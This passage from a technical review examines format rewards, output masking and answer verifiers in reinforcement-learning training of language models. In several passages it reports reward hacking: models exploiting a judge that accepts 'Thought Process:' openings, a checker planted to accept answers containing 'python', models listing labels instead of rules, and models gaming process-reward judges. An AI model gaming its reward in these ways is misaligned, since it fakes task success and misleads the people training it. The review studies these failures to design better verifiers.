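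He, Qu and colleagues (2025) report in *FrameThinker* that a model stopped taking actions in this way. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can process images, to answer questions about long videos. The model starts with a few frames spread across the video. It can then request more frames from a particular stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or give its answer. When they included a format reward, the number of actions fell rapidly early in training.

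They explain that the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward. A model that answered immediately, even at random, could get the format reward with little risk, while a model that tried to look at more frames might make a format error and get nothing. The evidence is a fall in the number of actions rather than a measured loss of accuracy, but a model that no longer looks at the video has lost the skill the training was meant to teach.

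The problem occurred even though this model had already learned the syntax. Before reinforcement learning, He and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 2,392 examples of correctly written actions.

The researchers dropped the format reward and tried rewarding the model's actions instead. When every action earned a bonus, whether or not the answer was right, training often collapsed. The model repeated one simple action in a loop or tried to take several in a single turn, and its reasoning became repetitive. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct stopped this collapse. The model still sometimes took actions that contradicted its reasoning, such as requesting different frames from the ones its reasoning had just selected, so the researchers added a check that gave those rollouts no reward. Trained this way on a set of questions about short films, the model got 56.1% right, compared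 with 27.8% for the original model.

A format reward could use the same condition. In the group of eight, suppose a correct answer earns 1, plus 0.2 if it is boxed, and a wrong answer earns 0, boxed or not. A group with no correct answers then provides no training signal about boxes. The drawback is that a model that rarely answers correctly will also learn the format slowly.

### Where a format reward helped

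The best evidence for format rewards comes from *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its models use their memory to answer questions that would normally require a search engine. The model writes a search query, then writes the results itself, and repeats this until it can answer. The format has separate tags for the reasoning, queries, results and final answer.

The reward includes the same small format part as in the example. A correct answer earns 1 in the right format and 0.9 in the wrong one, and a wrong answer earns 0.1 in the right format and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the format part. Both models did better with it on every benchmark, including general knowledge questions and questions that require combining several facts. Without it, their responses grew much longer.

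Fan and colleagues argue that the format supports reasoning by making the model break a question into parts and retrieve what it knows about each one. Without the format, they say, the models reasoned less coherently and used their own knowledge less. This resembles the earlier finding that a template can help a model that would otherwise answer too quickly.

The paper claims the benefit for both base and instruction-tuned models, but its comparison covers only the two instruction-tuned Llamas. The base models did gain less from the full training method, which included the format reward. After training, the 3B base model averaged 30.5%, against 35.2% for its instruction-tuned counterpart, and the 8B base model averaged 34.4%, against 43.1%. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the format, since instruction-tuned models may also be better at recalling facts.

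Early in training, the responses became shorter and contained fewer searches, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the models adapting to the format. *MEM1* and *FrameThinker* report similar early declines. In *SSRL*, however, the 8B model later learned to break questions down and check its own work. The penalty for a format error was only 0.1, so the model could experiment without losing much reward, though nobody has tested whether this is why it recovered.

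Format incentives affected Llama-3.1-8B very differently depending on the setting. Responses grew very long both when Zeng and colleagues added a format penalty for the base version and when Fan and colleagues removed a format reward for the instruction-tuned version. Very long responses are therefore a sign of unstable training in general, and we can't tell from them whether a format reward caused the instability.

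In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied DeepSeek's general approach to a base model with a trillion parameters. The model reportedly exploited a loose format requirement during training, but a stricter one with an explicit ending worked. An explicit ending would be particularly useful in their set-up because the first stage of training gives longer correct answers a stronger training signal, which encourages the model to keep writing. The reasoning became so long and repetitive that the researchers retrained the base model on shortened versions of the solutions before continuing.

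A rule about where an answer ends does not restrict how the model reasons before that point. Tang and colleagues also report that the model began to structure its reasoning clearly without explicit supervision. If so, a developer who wants readable reasoning from a very large model may not need to reward layout.

### When the task already enforces the format

*InftyThink+* (2026), which trains models to reason in rounds and pass a summary from each round to the next, argues for leaving out the format reward. If a model can't complete the task without following the format, the task reward already enforces the format. An additional format reward lets the model earn points without doing the task.

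The argument applies well to *MEM1* and *FrameThinker*. In *FrameThinker*, an invalid action causes an error that ends the attempt, so the model can't earn the reward for accuracy. In *MEM1*, a query without the right tags never reaches the search engine. The share of valid actions in *MEM1* rose without any format penalty, as expected if the argument is right.

It applies less well to *SSRL*, where the model writes its own search results. No outside software has to read the query, so a badly tagged query can still lead to a correct answer, and only the format reward directly pushes the model to keep the structure. This may be why a format reward helped in *SSRL* but hurt in the two studies where the software already rejected malformed actions.

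The argument also assumes that the model sometimes succeeds. If 55% of actions are valid, a rollout with three actions has a 17% chance of being valid throughout, so a group of eight will usually contain at least one. If only 10% of actions are valid, the chance is one in a thousand, and the task reward has almost nothing to work with. A developer then has to teach the format in some other way, for example with a format reward early in training or with worked examples before it starts. (Constrained decoding during training is another option, which the next section discusses.)

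Training on worked examples first can also lower accuracy. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general instructions and answers before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, its average score on mathematics was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 48.2% with 10 steps of it, 44.6% with 20, and 34.0% with 4,000. They believe that imitating the examples made the model explore less. But the examples were thousands of ordinary answers to all kinds of requests, and a small set that teaches only the syntax, like the one in *FrameThinker*, may do less harm.

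### What separates the cases

Each of the four studies below compared training with a format reward to training without one. They directly tested only this comparison, so the explanations for their different results are inferences.

| Study | Did the model follow the format at the start? | Size of the format reward | What the format covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama poorly, Qwen well | −1, against +1 for a correct answer | The final answer | Llama collapsed, Qwen declined later |
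| Zhou and colleagues | About 55% of actions valid | −1, against +1 for each of two answers | Notes, queries and answer | Score of 0.466 instead of 0.709 |
| He and colleagues | Yes, after fine-tuning | About equal to the accuracy reward | Reasoning and actions | Far fewer actions |
| Fan and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, rate not given | 0.1 out of 1 | The whole reasoning process | Better on every benchmark |

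A format penalty should do less harm to a model that already follows the format. The contrast between Llama and Qwen supports this, since the same penalty harmed Llama almost at once and Qwen only later. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test, but the two models differ in many other ways, including their mathematical ability. Qwen and the fine-tuned video model also both had problems even though they could already follow the format, so compliance at the start may delay or reduce the harm without preventing it.

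The size of the format reward separates the results more clearly. In the three studies that found harm, breaking the format lowered the reward about as much as a wrong answer did, or more, while in *SSRL*, which found a benefit, it lowered the reward by a tenth of what a correct answer earned. The arithmetic of the eight rollouts gives a reason to expect this pattern, and He and colleagues attribute their result to the size of the reward. But none of the four studies reports training the same model on the same task with several different format-reward weights, so the pattern could come from something else that *SSRL* did differently.

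These four studies do not show that a format covering the reasoning does more harm than one that only marks the answer, even though models lose accuracy when they have to reason inside a format. Requiring a box around the final answer did harm in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, whereas rewarding tags throughout the response helped in *SSRL*. Coverage may still matter indirectly, because a format with many parts gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If each mistake greatly reduces the reward, the safest response is a short one with few parts, and the models in both *MEM1* and *FrameThinker* moved in that direction. If mistakes reduce it only slightly, as in *SSRL*, the model can keep the longer structure and learn to use it.

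## Should outputs be constrained during reinforcement learning, and which part of them?

The evidence favours leaving the reasoning free during training and fixing only the form of the final answer. That evidence is indirect, because none of the training studies below compares constraining the whole output, constraining only the answer, and constraining nothing. It is less clear whether software should enforce the answer's form with a mask, which can make every finished rollout readable but also changes what the model learns from it.

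### Why fix the answer at all?

A verifier checks only some features of a rollout, but training makes the whole rollout more or less probable. If a feature that the verifier ignores or misjudges correlates with reward, the model can learn that feature instead of the task.

Suppose the verifier for the Eliza problem is a language model that reads the whole reply and wrongly accepts anything that opens with "Thought process:". In a group of eight rollouts, three reach the correct answer of $460, four are wrong, and one contains only that opening. The verifier accepts four rollouts, so under GRPO the reply with only the opening gets an advantage of +1, the same as the three correct ones. Because the opening is always rewarded and only three of the other seven rollouts are, training will tend to make the opening more common.

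*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and describes a real case of this kind. Zhao and colleagues trained a model using a language-model judge with this weakness, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a rule-based checker for arithmetic. When the word "python" made the checker accept wrong answers, the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so gained too little reward.

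A canonical final answer leaves less room for such errors. If the verifier reads only the contents of `\boxed{460}` and compares them with the reference, a stock opening or a confident tone can't earn reward directly. The verifier can also be a simple program. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers for mathematics and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. When the researchers instead used a language model they had fine-tuned as a verifier, the model being trained against it learned to exploit it.

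Huang and colleagues compared verifiers, so that result doesn't measure the benefit of a canonical answer. A direct test would train the same model twice with the same verifier, once with answers in a canonical form and once with answers in any form, and count how often wrong answers earned reward. None of the other training studies below makes this comparison.

### How a mask changes the update

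For each token in a rollout, the trainer computes how a small change in the model's parameters would change the logarithm of that token's probability. It then scales this gradient by the rollout's advantage. Masking divides the model's own probability $\pi(a)$ for an allowed token $a$ by the feasible mass $Z$, so the gradient for the masked probability $\pi_C(a)$ has two terms:

$$\nabla \log \pi_C(a) = \nabla \log \pi(a) - \nabla \log Z.$$

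The first is the ordinary update. The second cancels the part of that update that would raise the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the model is about to write Eliza's wages and gives probabilities of 0.1 to `460`, 0.1 to `450` and 0.8 to a dollar sign. The mask blocks the dollar sign, so $Z$ is 0.2 and each number has a masked probability of 0.5. The software samples `460`, and the rollout has an advantage of +1. The last two columns show how strongly the update pushes each token's score up or down (the model converts these scores into probabilities).

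| Next token | Model's probability | Masked probability | Push, mask included in update | Push, mask left out of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `460` | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| `450` | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| `$` | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

If the update includes the mask, it teaches the model only to prefer 460 to 450. Without the mask, most of the reduction in probability falls on the dollar sign, so the model mainly learns about format.

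If the mask will stay on after training, including it in training gives the correct gradient for the system people will use. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020), which studies reinforcement learning outside language models, proves that masking invalid actions gives a valid policy gradient. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trains agents to play a strategy game, reports that sampling with a mask and updating without it can work equally well on simple tasks but does worse in the full game.

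When the mask allows only one token, as it often does for JSON's field names and punctuation, the masked update doesn't train the model to produce that token without the mask. The token's masked probability is 1 whatever probability the model originally gave it, so its gradient is zero. If developers later remove the mask, the model may not follow the format.

Leaving the mask out of the update doesn't reliably solve this problem. If the mask applies from the first token, all eight rollouts in a group begin with the same forced brace after the same prompt. Their advantages add up to zero, so their gradients on the brace cancel, provided the algorithm gives each rollout equal weight. If a forced token instead comes after free reasoning, training makes it more probable after reasoning that earned a high reward and less probable after reasoning that did not.

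Errors can also arise because one program usually generates the rollouts and another computes the updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities because of numerical details, even when they run the same model. The discrepancy is much larger when only the first program applies the mask. In the example, the first program drew `460` with probability 0.5, but the second computes 0.1, a fifth of the correct value.

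Many algorithms multiply the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and stop updating on the token once the update has moved that ratio outside a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If the trainer takes 0.5 as the old probability and 0.1 as the new one, the ratio is 0.2 before the model has changed at all. The token then gets a fifth of the intended update if its advantage is positive, and none if its advantage is negative.

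The same issue arises when software samples only from the most probable tokens. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses correction weights because the sampler's probabilities cover only those tokens, while the trainer's cover the whole vocabulary. The *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler remedy for a speech model, applying the same constraints when generating the output and when computing the update.

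### Training under a grammar

*GrammarRL*, from September 2026, uses a mask to generate rollouts but leaves it out of the rewards and the update. The paper's reason is that masking can give a high probability to a valid output that would be very unlikely without the mask.

The method trains Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to translate English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), assign scientific abstracts to a field and subfield, and extract the names of people, places and organisations. For each input, it samples three outputs and adds a fourth from beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the most probable finished one.

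Training uses no reference answers. A frozen copy of the model scores each output with two rewards. The direct reward measures how probable the output is given the input, and the reverse reward measures how well the frozen copy can recover the input from the output. All scores below come from masked decoding. Glosses are scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the other tasks with F1, which combines precision and recall.

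| Task | 1B, untrained | 1B, trained | 8B, untrained | 8B, trained | 8B, untrained with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 34.2 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 75.4 | 63.2 |
| Abstracts | 38.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 56.0 | 51.2 |
| Names | 43.5 | 57.8 | 75.2 | 78.7 | 85.7 |

Training improved every score, although beam search without training was better at extracting names. A model can learn to adapt to a grammar through training. On one test sentence, the untrained 1B model began with `THE`, to which it gave a probability of 0.82. The grammar then allowed only glosses beginning with those letters, so the model had to write `THEREFORE-DESC`. The trained model avoided that opening.

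These results don't show that masking during training helps a model reason. The experiments don't include a model trained on unmasked rollouts, so the gains could come from the rewards alone. The outputs are also short and contain no chain of thought, and the paper doesn't test general reasoning.

The experiments show that a model can learn shortcuts within a grammar. Before training, the 1B model left empty 8.6% of the name fields that should have had a value. After training on the direct reward alone, it left 23.7% of them empty. The grammar always allows an empty field, and the direct reward doesn't penalise missing information. With the reverse reward alone, the share was only 2.1%, but the overall score was 54.8, compared with 59.7 for the direct reward. The model was probably filling fields with wrong names or filling ones that should have stayed empty. A mixture with a 25% weight on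 the reverse reward scored 62.5.

### Training with a validator instead of a mask

*Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a model to produce valid JSON by itself. The model writes JSON for one of about 37,000 real schemas, and a validator scores the result by the proportion of correct tokens, so one missing bracket doesn't reduce the reward to zero. A learned reward model provides a second score.

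The schema tests required the output to match the schema and, in some cases, to contain a specified string or follow a written formatting rule. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these tests rose from 36.5% to 79.7%, compared with 60.6% after fine-tuning on examples. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 72.5%, compared with 56.5% after fine-tuning.

A shorter experiment on the 3B model separated the effects of some of the method's parts. An ordinary all-or-nothing reward raised accuracy only to 31.2%. Adding partial credit raised it to 35.6%, and letting the model reason about the structure in comments inside the JSON raised it to 44.9%. Letting the model reason therefore helped more than partial credit, even though the task was to get the format right.

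Lu and colleagues also compared their model with constrained decoding, which scored 7.7%. But the decoding software rejected most of the requests as unsupported, so this score is weak evidence about masking.

They conclude that their training preserves general reasoning, but their reasoning tests all required answers in JSON, and the results are mixed:

| Model | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | MATH-500 before (%) | MATH-500 after (%) |
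|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.0 | 84.2 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

Reinforcement learning did less damage than fine-tuning, which lowered the 8B model's MATH-500 score from 85.6% to 63.8%. However, the score reported for GPT-4o, a much stronger model, is only 41.4%, so there may be a problem with the MATH-500 figures. There was also no free-text test, so we can't tell whether the training changed how well the models reason outside JSON.

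### Two ways to mark the same answer

Even a light format can affect accuracy. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R³L*, tested four models with two formats that leave room for free reasoning. One requires the model to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, and the other requires it to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The table gives some of their results before any reinforcement learning.

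| Model | Benchmark | Box (%) | Tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 73.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 92.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 62.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | OlympiadBench | 43.2 | 50.4 |

The two Qwen2.5 models lost about 7 points on GSM8K when they used tags, while Qwen3-4B gained about 7 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' earlier training, since Qwen2.5's instruction tuning used boxes heavily and Qwen3's training was closer to the tagged format.

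Reinforcement learning closed the gap between the box and tag formats only when the training problems were similar to the test problems. After training with GRPO on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 79.8% on that benchmark with a box and 81.4% with tags. After training on DAPO, a different collection of mathematics problems, it scored 57.6% on GSM8K with a box and 47.4% with tags. Both scores had fallen, and the gap had grown to 10 points. A trainer should therefore start with a format the model already uses, and compare trained models using the same format.

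### When a verifier rejects a correct answer

A trainer who allows answers in any form needs a verifier that can recognise them. Rule-based verifiers normalise an answer, for example by removing spaces, before comparing it with the reference, but published measurements suggest they still reject many correct answers.

- Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on Skywork-OR1, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On general science questions, one verifier rejected 53%.
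- In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. Xu and colleagues, in another of the surveyed studies, audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. (That is a share of the rejections, so it isn't comparable with the other rates.)
- Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four verifier configurations. The best accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%.

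Many of the failures in Xin's test are easy to fix. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures for the default configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used library. But a program generated the rewrites, so the test measures how brittle the verifiers are and doesn't estimate how many rewards a real training run would lose.

The effect on training depends on why the verifier rejects an answer. Suppose all eight rollouts calculate Eliza's wages correctly, but the verifier rejects one for writing "460." with a full stop. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the model learns to leave out the full stop, which does no harm. But if the reference answer to a geometry problem is 90° and the verifier rejects all eight rollouts for giving the equivalent 0.5π, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from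 the problem. A prompt that asks for the angle in degrees would avoid this.

Models seem to learn less when the verifier rejects correct answers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based verifier, then repeated the training with a small language model that rechecked the answers the rules had rejected. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 26% longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also uses a language model to recheck rejected answers. Rechecking recovers some correct answers, but it reintroduces a language-model verifier that the model in training might learn to exploit.

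### Comparing the three designs

| Design | Reasoning | Update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain the whole rollout | Under the mask | Must account for the mask at every step | The model may reason worse and come to depend on the mask |
| Constrain only the final answer | Free | Must account for the mask in the last few tokens | The model must give an answer even if it hasn't found one |
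| Constrain nothing and normalise in the verifier | Free | Ordinary | The verifier may reject correct answers |

Constraining the whole rollout makes most sense when the output is a structured object, as in *GrammarRL*. For mathematics, it carries the accuracy losses described in earlier sections into training, because the model has to practise reasoning within the required format. Training might teach the model to reason well in that format, but neither *GrammarRL* nor Lu and colleagues test this.

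Masking can still help during training. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that when a model trained without masking learns to avoid invalid actions in situations it has seen, it can also become less likely to take valid actions in situations it hasn't. The paper studies reinforcement learning in general, so how much the finding matters for language models is uncertain.

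Constraining only the answer would help most when a model reasons correctly but often fails to follow the format. In the previous section's group of eight, four rollouts reached the correct answer, 460, but only one put it in a box. Under a strict verifier, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training discourages three correct solutions as much as the four wrong ones. Suppose the software instead lets the model finish reasoning and then forces it to fill in a box. If the model copies its answers accurately, all four correct rollouts earn the reward and get an advantage of +1, while the wrong ones get −1.

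However, a model forced to answer before it has reached a conclusion will sometimes guess correctly, and training would then reinforce the unfinished reasoning that came before the guess. A trainer could reduce this by giving no reward to rollouts that reach the length limit before the model has finished reasoning. The trainer would also need to keep using the mask after training, or check that the model still writes the box without it.

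Leaving the output unconstrained avoids both problems, and the prompt can still specify a canonical answer format. This is a sensible default for a model that already follows the format, since a mask would change little. The verifier can ignore spaces and final punctuation, and the trainer can check a sample of rejected answers for correct ones. If many correct rollouts still receive no reward because of their format, masking the final answer is worth trying.

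### What a canonical answer cannot check

A correct boxed answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose a rollout calculates Eliza's pay as $10 for each of her 45 hours plus a flat $10 for overtime. The total, $460, is correct, so the rollout receives the full reward and training reinforces the wrong method. For a 50-hour week, that method gives $510, but the correct answer is $520. Testing the trained model on the same problems with different numbers would expose some of these errors.

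Models do learn such shortcuts. In a study by Helff and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to find a logical rule that sorted examples into classes, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. On up to 74% of the hard problems, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

A simple checker can also accept a correctly formatted wrong number. One of Xin's four configurations allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

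Scoring the reasoning as well would catch some bad methods, but it would also give the model more text it can use to influence the score. Process reward models, which judge individual steps, can reward how a solution is written. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the reward one model gained by training against such a judge disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. In another experiment, a model trained on a process reward fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K.
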